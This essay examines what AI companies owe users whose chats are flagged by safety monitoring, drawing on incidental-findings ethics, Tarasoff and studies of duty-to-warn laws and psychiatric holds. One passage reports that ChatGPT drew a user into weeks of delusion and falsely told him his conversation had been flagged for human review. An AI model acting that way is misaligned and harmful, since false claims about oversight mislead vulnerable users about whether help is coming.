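# What AI developers owe users when safety monitoring reveals something about their mental state

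## Incidental findings and what safety monitoring of AI conversations detects

An incidental finding is a result of possible importance to a person that turns up in a test or study with a different aim. The usual example is an unrelated mass that a researcher notices on a volunteer's brain scan during a memory experiment. Companies that run AI chatbots now make similar findings when they scan conversations for danger and misuse. A classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) may mark a user's messages as suicidal when the user wanted company or help with an essay. In both cases, someone else holds information about a person's health that the person did not request and may not know exists.

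Medicine and research ethics have long had rules about when someone who holds such information should pass it on, what consent they need, and who else must be told. When safety monitoring flags a chat because the user may be suicidal, manic, deluded or violent, whether those rules apply to the company depends first on what kind of finding the flag is.

The brain scan is a real case. *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which advised the US president, describes a medical student who joined a memory study and learned from the researcher that her scan looked wrong. She had treatment and believes it saved her life. The report also describes a marathon runner who collapsed from drinking too much water. The emergency team found a small brain tumor, which she and her doctors decided to monitor without treating. Almost ten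 years later she was still worrying about it, though it might never harm her.

*Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf, Lawrenz and colleagues, 2008) defines an incidental finding in research as one about an individual participant that has potential health or reproductive importance, arises in the course of the research, and lies beyond the aims of the study. Its examples are mostly physical or genetic. It mentions suicidality that a researcher notices in a study of something else, but sets such "social and behavioral" findings aside, noting that some are harder to ascertain and that the law may require researchers to report signs of abuse. Its recommendations therefore don't cover suicidality, the finding that most resembles a chatbot flag.

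### Five kinds of result

People who know a test expect many of its incidental findings, and others come from a deliberate search, even though the word "incidental" suggests surprise. The Presidential Commission therefore sorts individual results by what the tester was trying to learn.

| Kind of finding | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Looks for A and gets a result about A | A test of a child's immunity before a chickenpox vaccination |
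| Anticipatable incidental | Looks for A and learns B, which the test has a known tendency to reveal | Tests on a kidney donor and recipient show that they are not the blood relatives they thought they were |
| Unanticipatable incidental | Looks for A and learns C, which nobody could have connected with the test at the time | A genetic testing company identifies a health risk from an association that scientists discovered after the customer sent in a sample |
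| Secondary | Looks for A and, on expert advice, also looks for D | A laboratory that sequences a genome to diagnose one disease also checks a recommended list of other genes |
| Discovery | Runs a broad test to see whatever is there | A whole-body "wellness scan" |

An anticipatable finding need not be common. It only has to be a known possibility, which means the tester can mention it beforehand. Graham, Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *Taking it to the bank*, give the example of a past stroke that caused no symptoms, which brain scans reveal in 7.2% of healthy volunteers. Having a plan for such a finding does not always mean disclosing it. Many people argue that doctors often should not reveal misattributed paternity, for instance. (Graham and colleagues use "secondary finding" more loosely than the Commission does, for anything outside the main target, whether or not anyone looked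 for it.)

### When a finding is good enough to act on

Analytic validity is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, for this person and this sample. Research brain scans show less anatomical detail than clinical ones, as Wolf and colleagues point out, so an odd patch on the image may not be a mass. Clinical validity is whether the measured thing indicates the condition or risk that people take it to indicate. A very small lung nodule in a non-smoker can be real but almost certainly harmless. Actionability is whether acting on the finding is likely to help the person. A genetic predisposition to malignant hyperthermia, a life-threatening reaction to certain anesthetics, is highly actionable because doctors can choose other drugs.

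A classifier can be accurate at detecting conversations about suicide but unreliable at detecting suicidal users. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, runs a suicide and self-harm classifier that flags both possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide. Anthropic's written protocol extends detection to users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. These flags suit the classifier's purpose, which is to decide when to show support resources, and a novelist loses very little by seeing an unneeded helpline number. But anyone who takes the same flag to mean that the novelist is suicidal has a false positive. An accuracy figure therefore means little until the company says whether it measures detection of conversations about suicide or of suicidal users.

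Even if a classifier correctly detects that a user is expressing suicidal thoughts, that does not establish how often people who write such things go on to harm themselves, which is a question of clinical validity. Actionability then depends on what the company does with the finding. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

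### From conversation to response

Monitoring generally has four stages: the conversation, an automated flag, human review of some flagged conversations, and a response. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) traces a similar sequence for reports to the police and notes what changes at each step. During the conversation, the company uses the user's words to produce a reply. At detection, it also checks them for signs of risk. At review, a person reads them. The company may then share them externally, sometimes with the user's account details.

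OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the middle stages of ChatGPT's safety monitoring in unusual detail. The automated tools include classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a case, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the account or send the case on for deeper investigation.

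The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. One reviewer, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Some responses do not wait for a reviewer, such as Anthropic's helpline banner, which appears in the active conversation when the classifier fires.

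The possible responses differ mainly in who learns something. The chatbot can change its reply, by being more careful or suggesting that the user talk to someone. This may not require a flag, since developers also train the chatbot to recognize distress. The company can show a helpline message. On Claude, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the user may see helplines or an offer to make a short safety plan for when suicidal thoughts arise. The company can also tell users that its system flagged them. ChatGPT comes close to this for adults who have named a friend or relative as a safety contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that when monitoring detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may hear about it.

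Other responses inform third parties. An alert goes to a parent, a chosen contact or a crisis service, while a police referral goes to law enforcement without a request from any authority. Cheon and colleagues distinguish the two because an alert mainly leads to care, whereas a referral can turn a conversation into evidence. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* made a similar distinction. It reserved police referral for imminent threats of serious physical harm to others and, citing privacy, excluded self-harm cases.

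The last option is to count cases without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes measuring rare signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking across its users to improve the model. This may help future users a good deal, but it does nothing directly for the people counted.

### Findings a company looks for

"Incidental" is an awkward word for a flag from a classifier designed to detect suicide risk, because the company was looking for that risk, even though the user did not ask it to. Under the Presidential Commission's scheme, the flag counts as a finding the company sought, but its category depends on what counts as the test. It is a secondary finding if the test is the chatbot service as a whole, whose main purpose is to answer people, and a primary finding if the test is the classifier.

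True incidental findings still occur. A reviewer who opens a conversation to check for planned violence may see signs of mania instead. Such a finding is anticipatable, because people who review troubled conversations professionally know that some will contain signs of mania.

The same information can also move from one category to another, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that early that year the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble came in March, when users emailed chief executive Sam Altman describing extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT had shed light on the mysteries of the universe. By November the company was searching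 for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

Genetics went through the same change, and its terminology had to be revised. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) advised laboratories that sequence a patient's genome to also look for certain other disease variants, regardless of the patient's preference. It called the results "incidental findings" even though the search was deliberate, and later replaced the term with "secondary findings". *A Path to Implement Precision Child Health Cardiovascular Medicine* attributes the new name to the desire for laboratories to actively search for these variants, and adds that the revised guidelines let patients opt out. *Genomic Diagnosis for Pediatric Disorders* says that laboratories should specifically look for the listed genes, which are "therefore not incidental". The list began with 56 genes and keeps growing; the update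 announced in ACMG (2025) added three. The Presidential Commission had expected this. Once a profession decides that a finding matters enough to disclose, people start looking for it.

The label matters because researchers have different duties for findings they come across by chance and findings they look for. In the Commission's view, researchers have no general duty to look for secondary findings, since the effort would take resources away from the research, but they do have a duty to plan for whatever their methods are known to turn up. If they choose to search for more, an ethics board should approve the plan and participants should hear about it before they agree to take part. Before the first result arrives, anyone who chooses to look should therefore know how good the test is and have something to offer the people it identifies. A company that switches on a suicide classifier has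 chosen to look, so it should be prepared for the classifier to identify users at risk.

Once monitoring has produced a finding, it probably matters less whether the company was looking for it. Graham and colleagues discuss a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm to others when they can do so at little sacrifice to themselves. The duty applies whether or not the rescuer was searching. Graham and colleagues doubt that it applies straightforwardly to researchers who work with stored data, because they may have no practical way to reach the people concerned, and the data may be years old. A chatbot company, by contrast, has current information and a way to reach the user while the user is still typing.

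If examining users' conversations creates duties, companies have an incentive not to examine them. The Commission saw the same temptation in research and wrote that researchers should not design studies with the explicit purpose of avoiding incidental findings. They need a sound scientific, practical or ethical reason to leave data unexamined. For a chatbot company, respect for users' privacy could be such a reason, but the wish to avoid responsibility could not.

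### The inference and the monitoring

A company could tell a flagged user what its system inferred about their health, for example that they may be suicidal. It could also tell them that the system flagged their conversation and an employee read it. The rules on incidental findings deal almost entirely with the inference, because a volunteer in a scanner already knows about the scan. A chatbot user may not know about either the monitoring or the inference.

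Under current practice, users often learn either that a company examined their account or that it inferred something about their mental state, but not both. A user who sees a helpline banner may suspect such an inference but has to guess how the company made it. A user banned for violent content learns that the company examined the account, but learns nothing about their own health.

Each disclosure also has a different justification. Whether to share the inference depends on whether it is valid and whether the user can do anything with it. If the classifier wrongly flags a novelist's draft, there is no health information to return, and telling her that she appears suicidal helps nobody. But she still has a claim to know that a stranger read her draft, and the error arguably makes that claim stronger. However, telling people about monitoring may stop them from confiding at all. Cheon and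 colleagues cite earlier research in which fear of coercive intervention led people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians.

Cheon and colleagues reviewed 27 public documents from six major US AI companies and found no statement about whether a user would later learn of a police referral. They recommend telling the user once the danger has passed, but would not make this a requirement, partly because none of the confidentiality rules they compared requires it and partly because telling the user too early could defeat the purpose of the referral.

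Users who ask the chatbot directly may get a false answer. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into weeks of delusion about saving the world. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that the conversation was marked for human review. ChatGPT made this up; it could neither start a review nor see whether the monitoring system had flagged anything, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. The warning that OpenAI added with Trusted Contact in May 2026 does connect the chatbot to the monitoring system, but only for self-harm and only for adults who have nominated a contact.

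## From 1976: what clinicians owe patients and the people patients threaten

Under the common law (the rules judges have built up case by case), people generally have no duty to control another person's behavior or warn those it endangers. Courts make an exception for anyone in a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the likely victim, so a clinician who hears a patient threaten someone may have to act.

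Treating a patient creates such a relationship. By agreeing to treat the patient, the clinician takes on some responsibility for the patient's safety. The clinician also has training that the patient lacks, so the law expects the skill of an ordinary member of the profession, which is more than it expects of a passer-by. Patients depend on that skill because most of them cannot read their own scans. They also tell a therapist things they would tell nobody else, because they expect confidentiality. A therapist may therefore be the only person who knows about a danger, and may have promised not to reveal it.

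A clinician's ordinary duty is to tell the patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California gave the example of a doctor who must warn a patient whose condition or medication makes driving dangerous. Suppose a patient sees a doctor about headaches, and the doctor discovers that the patient has seizures. The patient may not welcome the news but needs it before driving. Telling the patient also protects other road users without breaking confidentiality.

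That solution fails when the danger is the patient's own intention. A patient who plans to kill someone already knows about the plan, so the clinician has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

The case reached the court before any trial, so the facts here are what the victim's parents alleged. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California at Berkeley, was an outpatient at the university's hospital. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to detain him. Officers picked Poddar up but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from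 Tarasoff.

The director of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered all copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and told staff to take no further steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tatiana's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On October 27, shortly after she returned, Poddar killed her.

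Her parents sued the therapists, the university and the police. The therapists replied that they owed nothing to a woman who was not their patient. The majority disagreed. When a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, "he incurs an obligation to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to warn her, calling the police, or taking some other reasonable step. Moore had called the police. But the therapists knew that Poddar was free again, and the court ruled that the parents could sue over the failure to warn Tatiana after that. (State law gave the therapists immunity for failing to confine him.)

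The campus police also knew about the threat, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that it was asking only for ordinary professional skill, and that a wrong prediction would not by itself be negligence. In any case, Poddar's therapists had predicted correctly. The majority accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary and called this "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It thought a mistaken warning would harm a patient much less than mistaken confinement.

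The best-known line of the opinion is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But the court did not want therapists to report threats routinely, because therapy encourages patients to voice violent thoughts and few act on them. The court said therapists should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger to others, and even then should do it discreetly and protect as much of the patient's privacy as they can.

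Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He would have dropped the words about what a therapist "should" have determined, because he thought they would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

Justice Clark dissented outright. He argued that without a firm promise of confidentiality, some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, others would come but not speak openly, and patients whose therapists had informed on them would lose the trust that makes therapy work. He also expected therapists afraid of lawsuits to commit more harmless people to hospital. Clark was certain that the result would be "a net increase in violence". Economists have since tested parts of this claim.

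### Narrowing the duty

California's legislature limited the therapist's liability in 1985, in section 43.92 of the Civil Code. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012) sets out the current wording and its history. A psychotherapist is liable for failing to predict a patient's violence, or to protect people from it, only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". Rage with no particular target does not meet this test, and neither does mere resentment of a named person. This largely answers Mosk's objection, since a therapist who misses the signs is not liable unless the patient made such a threat.

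A therapist who hears such a threat avoids liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency. A 2006 amendment implied that other reasonable steps could also be enough. A 2012 amendment renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect", and the legislature stated that it intended no substantive change.

The law has also moved against therapists. In 2004 a California appeal court held in *Ewing v. Goldstein* that a trial judge had read the statute too narrowly by counting only threats that came directly from the patient. California therapists also have a separate duty to report serious threats of violence to the police. CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, guidance from the state's association of marriage and family therapists, explains that they must identify the patient to local police within 24 hours.

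Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat but do not require it. Four recognize no such duty in any form.

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, permits disclosure but does not require it. Under 45 C.F.R. § 164.512(j), a health provider must believe in good faith that a person or the public faces "a serious and imminent threat" to health or safety, and that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen it. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, which can include its target. The disclosure must also be consistent with other applicable law and professional ethics.

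Providers have considerable latitude in applying these conditions. The rule presumes good faith when a provider's belief rests on their own knowledge or on a credible account from someone who appears to know. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, goes further in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, saying it would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that a patient poses such a threat.

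The same rule lets providers help the police find a person who has admitted to a violent crime, unless the person made the admission in therapy or while asking for therapy. A therapist can still use the rule to prevent an attack.

In 2021 the department considered a proposal to remove the rule's requirement that the harm be serious and imminent. The Bazelon Center, a legal group that represents people with mental disabilities, objected in its *Bazelon Comments on HIPAA NPRM* (2021). It also objected to dropping the requirement of professional judgment from five of HIPAA's privacy exceptions. As of August 2026 the rule still required a threat to be both serious and imminent.

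### When the patient is the one in danger

*Tarasoff* and section 43.92 deal with violence against other people. When a patient is suicidal, there is no unsuspecting victim to warn. The therapist still owes the patient reasonable professional care, but that duty comes from treating the patient and does not automatically require telling anyone else.

However, HIPAA allows a clinician to inform family, friends, caregivers or the police without the patient's permission if there is a serious and imminent threat to the patient or to other people. California's evidence law also lifts the therapist's privilege when a patient is dangerous "to himself" and disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm.

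In most states, a clinician must act on a patient's serious threat to another person but has more discretion over whether to tell others that a patient is suicidal. This difference is reasonable because Tatiana Tarasoff could not protect herself from a plan she didn't know about, whereas suicidal patients know what they are thinking and can often help decide who else should know.

Involuntary hospitalization removes much of that distinction. Every US state allows it for people whose mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others, and both groups can be held in the same locked ward. In Pennsylvania an emergency physician can order a hold of up to five days, and only a court can extend it.

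### Evidence on warnings and hospitalization

In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Edwards (2014) tested Clark's prediction with homicide statistics. States adopted their duty-to-warn laws at different times, and some only permitted warnings. Edwards used these differences to estimate that the homicide rate rose by 0.4, or 5%, after a state imposed a mandatory duty.

An earlier version of the study, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, describes the full method. It covers 1981 to 2003, when about 80% of states changed their law. The model compares each state before and after the change, adjusting for national swings in homicide, the state's own trend, income, unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and many other factors. Laws that only permitted a warning had no statistically clear effect, although those estimates were imprecise.

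Edwards then looked for signs that the result was spurious. A duty-to-warn law should matter most when killer and victim know each other, since the therapist has to be able to identify the victim. The estimated effect was about seven percentage points larger when the analysis left out killings by strangers. The laws should not affect car theft, larceny or robbery, and on the whole they did not. Laws made by courts had effects similar to those passed by legislatures, which counts against the idea that politicians were simply reacting to rising crime.

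These checks make the finding hard to dismiss, but it is still quite indirect. Edwards had no data on individual patients, so he could not tell whether any killer had avoided therapy, kept quiet in it, or been turned away by a nervous therapist. He cites surveys in which 25% of therapists, and later 60%, reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent or sensitive matters. He warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

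The size of the effect is also surprising. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in the United States, killings by that group would have to rise by half to raise all homicides by 5%. Edwards answers that the relevant group is larger because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. That may be right, but the study's data cannot show how many such people there are.

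The study period creates two further limits. Many of the laws date from the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicide in cities, and Edwards had to estimate crack use from drug arrests and drug deaths. California, where *Tarasoff* was decided, contributes nothing to the main before-and-after estimate because its duty dates from 1976, before the data begin.

Clark also feared that therapists would protect themselves by hospitalizing people who did not need it. Edwards reports a 1980 survey in which psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients involuntarily after *Tarasoff*. Whether that increase matters depends on how hospitalization affects the additional patients. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines this effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

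Comparing people whom doctors hospitalize with people they send home reveals little about the effect of hospitalization, because doctors try to hospitalize those at most risk. Emanuel and colleagues got around this by using the way emergency departments assign cases. A doctor who becomes free takes the most urgent patient on the list, so which doctor a patient sees is close to random. Doctors near the lenient end of the range held 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end held 93%. If patients who happen to see stricter doctors do worse, hospitalization is the likely cause.

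The sample was 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023, of which 78% ended in hospitalization. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that 43% were judgment calls, meaning that some doctors would have hospitalized the person and others would not. The results apply to this group:

| Within three months of the evaluation | Without hospitalization | Added by hospitalization |
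|---|---|---|
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage point |

Hospitalization therefore nearly doubled both of the harms it is meant to prevent. This may be partly because it disrupted people's lives. Earnings fell by $1,128, or about 19%, in the quarter after the evaluation, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter ended up in one. The study found no convincing evidence that lost drug tolerance explained the deaths.

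The study does not show that hospitalization harms people whom every doctor would admit, because its method cannot measure the effect on them. Allegheny County also hospitalizes an unusually large share of the people it evaluates. In a place that admits fewer, the borderline patients would probably be more seriously ill and might benefit from hospitalization. The study counts suicides and overdoses together. It also assumes that the emergency doctor affects later outcomes only through the decision to hospitalize. This is plausible because other doctors handle the care on the ward, but no data can prove it.

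The people sent home had also been evaluated, and they usually left with a referral to outpatient care. So the main result does not show whether being taken to an emergency room helps or harms someone. Emanuel and colleagues tried to measure that separately, but their estimates were too imprecise to answer the question.

In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins welcomed the study as a landmark that challenges basic assumptions about whether hospitalization works.

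Together the two studies give Clark more support than the majority had in 1976. They count against mandatory duties to warn and against detaining people in doubtful cases. But neither includes data on what happened after a therapist warned someone, so a discreet warning about a specific and credible threat, which is what the court had in mind, may still save lives. They provide even less evidence about a therapist who hears that a patient is suicidal and, with the patient's agreement, calls the patient's sister.

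### Examination, follow-up and a license

A therapist who hears something alarming can ask the patient what they meant. The emergency doctors in Pennsylvania must evaluate a person within two hours of arrival, and they speak to that person and to whoever raised the concern. An AI company's reviewer works from text, and may have months of it, far more than an emergency doctor could learn in an evening. But the reviewer cannot see whether the user is drunk or ask a relative what happened that morning.

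A therapist who mistakes a figure of speech for a threat can also discover the error at the patient's next session and try to repair any damage. A company that has referred a user to the police has no such session, and it may never learn whether it was right.

Clinicians also answer to their profession, and a therapist who carelessly betrays a confidence or ignores a serious threat can lose their license. Cheon and colleagues point out that AI companies have no professional duty of confidentiality. Lior favors extending a narrow version of *Tarasoff* to these companies, but asks how developers or moderators could have the expertise to anticipate violence. The court in 1976 could define reasonable care as the skill that therapists ordinarily have, but people who review chatbot conversations have no comparable professional practice for a court to measure them against.

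## 1999 to 2018: when researchers must tell participants what they find

Researchers scan volunteers' brains to learn about people in general. They have not agreed to treat the volunteers, and the team may not include a doctor. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had duties because they had taken on a patient, so it is not obvious that researchers have similar duties to people they only study. Yet a researcher may be the only person who knows that a volunteer has a tumor. Chatbot companies are in a comparable position because they also hold health information about people they never agreed to treat.

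### Valid, serious and treatable

In 1999 the usual advice to researchers was not to tell participants what they found. That year, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission published *Research Involving Human Biological Materials*, which dealt with studies of stored blood, tissue and DNA. As Wolf and colleagues summarize its position, researchers should disclose individual results only in exceptional cases, when the findings were valid and confirmed, they had significant implications for the participant's health, and treatment was readily available.

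The commission also wanted researchers to decide in advance whether and how to reveal findings that merited disclosure. It made such a plan one of the conditions under which ethics boards, the committees that approve research on people, could presume that a study of coded samples carried minimal risk. (A coded sample has a number in place of a name, and someone holds the key that links the two.)

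Five years later, a working group at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research funder, set a numerical threshold for reporting genetic results to participants. NHLBI (2004) required a relative risk above 2.0, meaning that people with the variant are more than twice as likely to develop the disease as people without it. The disease also had to be fatal or otherwise serious, or matter for decisions about having children. In addition, a proven treatment or preventive measure had to exist.

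Relative risk alone is a poor guide to which results researchers should report, because doubling a risk of one in 100,000 still leaves a very small risk. NHLBI's *Reporting Genetic Results in Research Studies* gave priority to variants with high penetrance, meaning that a large share of carriers develop the disease. One of its examples is Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause the aorta to tear. Nearly everyone with the mutation develops the syndrome, ultrasound can show the aorta widening, and preventive surgery saves lives.

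Few results are that clear-cut. Both standards also required that a treatment be available before researchers disclosed a finding, so a participant with an incurable disease would not be told, even if she would have wanted to know in order to plan her life.

### The three categories of 2008

Wolf and colleagues dropped the treatment requirement for some findings. They based disclosure on what a reasonable participant would probably find important for their health or for decisions about having children, even if doctors could do nothing about it. This was a compromise between two positions they rejected as extreme. One would limit disclosure to findings that a clinician could use to avert grave harm. The other would disclose any accurate finding and let participants decide what mattered to them, which would make some research hard to tell apart from medical care.

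| Category | What the finding reveals | Examples | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong net benefit | A condition likely to be life-threatening, or a grave one that the participant can avoid or ease. Includes genetic risks of such conditions, for the participant or future children | Brain tumor; aneurysm; gene variants that cause a hereditary colorectal cancer | Disclose, unless the participant chose not to know |
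| Possible net benefit | A grave or serious condition that nobody can prevent or ease, but that the participant would probably want to know about. Includes some genetic information useful in deciding about children | A gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease; genes that predispose to schizophrenia | May disclose, unless the participant chose not to know |
| Unlikely net benefit | Something unlikely to be of serious importance, or whose importance nobody can establish | An unusually sized amygdala (a small structure in the brain); in most cases, misattributed paternity | Do not disclose |

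A life-threatening condition belongs in the first category even if no treatment exists. Under the recommendations, researchers should not disclose a finding if nobody can establish whether it matters, because the participant would face worry and follow-up tests with no likely benefit.

That rule excludes many findings, because scans often show something unexpected. The studies that Wolf and colleagues reviewed reported incidental findings in 13% to 84% of brain scans, depending partly on who volunteered and what counted as a finding. At most 1.2% of participants needed immediate referral to a doctor.

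#### Checking before telling

Researchers should verify a finding before telling a participant about it. They first check that the scan or sample belongs to that participant and was produced correctly. If feasible, they then look for the same anomaly in a second scan or sample.

A specialist, such as a neuroradiologist for a brain scan, then looks at the data without learning whose they are. The specialist says whether something suspicious is there and whether it is likely to matter, but does not make a diagnosis, because research data are often too crude for that. The lead researcher makes the final decision. Wolf and colleagues want studies to arrange this before they enroll anyone and to pay for it from the research budget. A brain-imaging study needs a specialist who can respond fast, since an aneurysm may need urgent treatment.

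Researchers should tell the participant about the finding directly. Under some consent forms of the time, the finding went to the participant's doctor instead. Wolf and colleagues objected that the doctor would probably enter it in the medical record before the participant had any say. Researchers should offer to inform the doctor, suggest one if the participant has none, and bring in a genetic counselor or other clinician if the news is hard to explain. They do not have to pay for treatment, but if many participants lack insurance, the researchers and the ethics board must work out beforehand how those people will get care.

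#### Consent, and no duty to search

During the consent process, researchers should explain what the study might find, how likely that is, and who will check it. Participants can then say which kinds of findings they want to receive. Without this conversation, they may assume that someone is screening their scan for disease and that hearing nothing means they are healthy. This is a version of the "therapeutic misconception", the mistaken belief that a study's procedures exist to benefit its participants.

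Researchers have no general duty to search for incidental findings, because their purpose is to produce general knowledge and many have no clinical training. But a researcher who is also the participant's doctor must notice what any competent doctor would notice in the same data. Anyone on the team who spots something worrying must report it to the lead researcher, who cannot ignore it.

#### Suicidality and other behavioral findings

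None of these recommendations covers a participant who seems suicidal. Wolf and colleagues set such "social and behavioral" findings aside, partly because they can be hard to ascertain, and returned to them only briefly. They noted that many states require researchers to report child abuse, elder abuse and suicide risk. Those laws don't cover some cases, such as a teenager in a brain-imaging study who shows signs of alcohol abuse. Researchers should decide in advance how they will respond to such cases, and people considering the study are entitled to know the plan, because discovery can hurt them as well as help them.

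Verifying these findings is a bigger obstacle than that short discussion suggests. A neuroradiologist can examine a shadow on a scan without the participant learning that anyone was concerned. It is much harder to check whether someone is suicidal without talking to them, and asking reveals the suspicion. The 2008 procedure protects participants from false alarms by requiring researchers to verify a finding before disclosing it, but with suicidality the two steps often happen together.

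### Why researchers owe participants anything

In *Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research*, Miller, Mello and Joffe reject the view that a study is a contract and researchers owe participants only what they promised. On that view, researchers could ignore incidental findings if the consent form did not mention them. They also find problems with the obvious alternatives. A doctor's duty to act in a patient's best interests does not apply to researchers, because they never agreed to do that for volunteers. The general duty to rescue people in serious danger covers an operable brain tumor, but most incidental findings are less urgent.

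To show that something more is needed, they imagine a medical researcher on the subway who notices a possibly cancerous mole on a stranger. They think it would be kind to mention it but not wrong to stay silent. In a survey in four European countries, only about a third of respondents approved of speaking up in a very similar case. If the same researcher sees the same mole while examining a volunteer, silence seems much worse, so something about the relationship must create the duty.

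#### Partial entrustment

In *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers* (2004), the philosopher Henry Richardson and his co-author Leah Belsky argued that researchers owe participants less than doctors owe patients but more than the study plan requires. "Ancillary care" is help that participants need but that isn't required for the study's science or safety.

Richardson's *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations* explains the idea with a story about a lawyer called Marvin. On a plane, a talkative stranger describes a lawsuit he means to file, and Marvin realizes that the claim will expire in three days. Marvin says nothing. Later, a potential client comes to his office with the same problem. Marvin doesn't want the case, but this time he has a special obligation to mention the deadline, because in his office he had agreed, as a professional, to receive private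 information.

Researchers need participants' consent to scan them, take their blood and ask about their medical history, because doing so without permission would invade their privacy. Richardson argues that, in return, researchers take on responsibility for responding properly to what they learn. He calls this model "partial entrustment" because participants entrust researchers with part of their health.

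A participant's claim has to pass two tests. The first is scope: did the researchers learn about the problem by doing something that needed the participant's permission? The second is strength, which depends on five things:

- how much difference care would make to the participant
- how far the participant depends on the researchers to get it
- how long and intensive the relationship is
- how much gratitude the researchers owe for any risk, pain or inconvenience
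- how much the care would cost the research, which counts against the claim

If researchers studying infectious disease find worms in African children, they should provide deworming pills, which are cheap and effective. In a harder, real case in Benin, researchers testing vaginal microbicides discovered that a participant had an ectopic pregnancy, which the product had not caused. She urgently needed surgery that was not available at the trial site, so the researchers paid for it at another clinic. Richardson admires their commitment but doubts that it was obligatory, given the cost of getting her there.

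Findings about behavior can meet the scope test. Richardson's example is a nurse who places an intravenous line for a study and discovers that the participant injects drugs. By the same reasoning, a suicidal remark in a study interview would fall within scope. But the model does not make researchers responsible for every problem a participant has. *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* gives the example of a malaria-prevention study, in which a participant's psychological needs would presumably fall outside the researchers' responsibility.

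#### The objection that research is not care

Some ethicists argue that researchers are scientists first, and that blurring the line between research and treatment misleads participants. Richardson agrees about the purpose of research but denies that it removes the duty. He changes the Benin case so that the research team has its own surgeon and operating room. He argues that if the team let the woman die because it was there to do research, it would be treating her merely as a source of data.

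Miller and colleagues accept more of the objection. Because research does not aim to improve participants' health, they think it odd to say that participants entrust their health to it. They base the duty on professional relationships in general. A plumber who notices termites in a basement should tell the homeowner, because the homeowner let him in and he can recognize damage that the homeowner might miss. They also cite *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a Minnesota case in which a doctor examined an injured man for an insurance company. The doctor found signs of an aortic aneurysm and told the company but not the man. Miller and colleagues think the doctor should have told the man, even though the man was not his patient.

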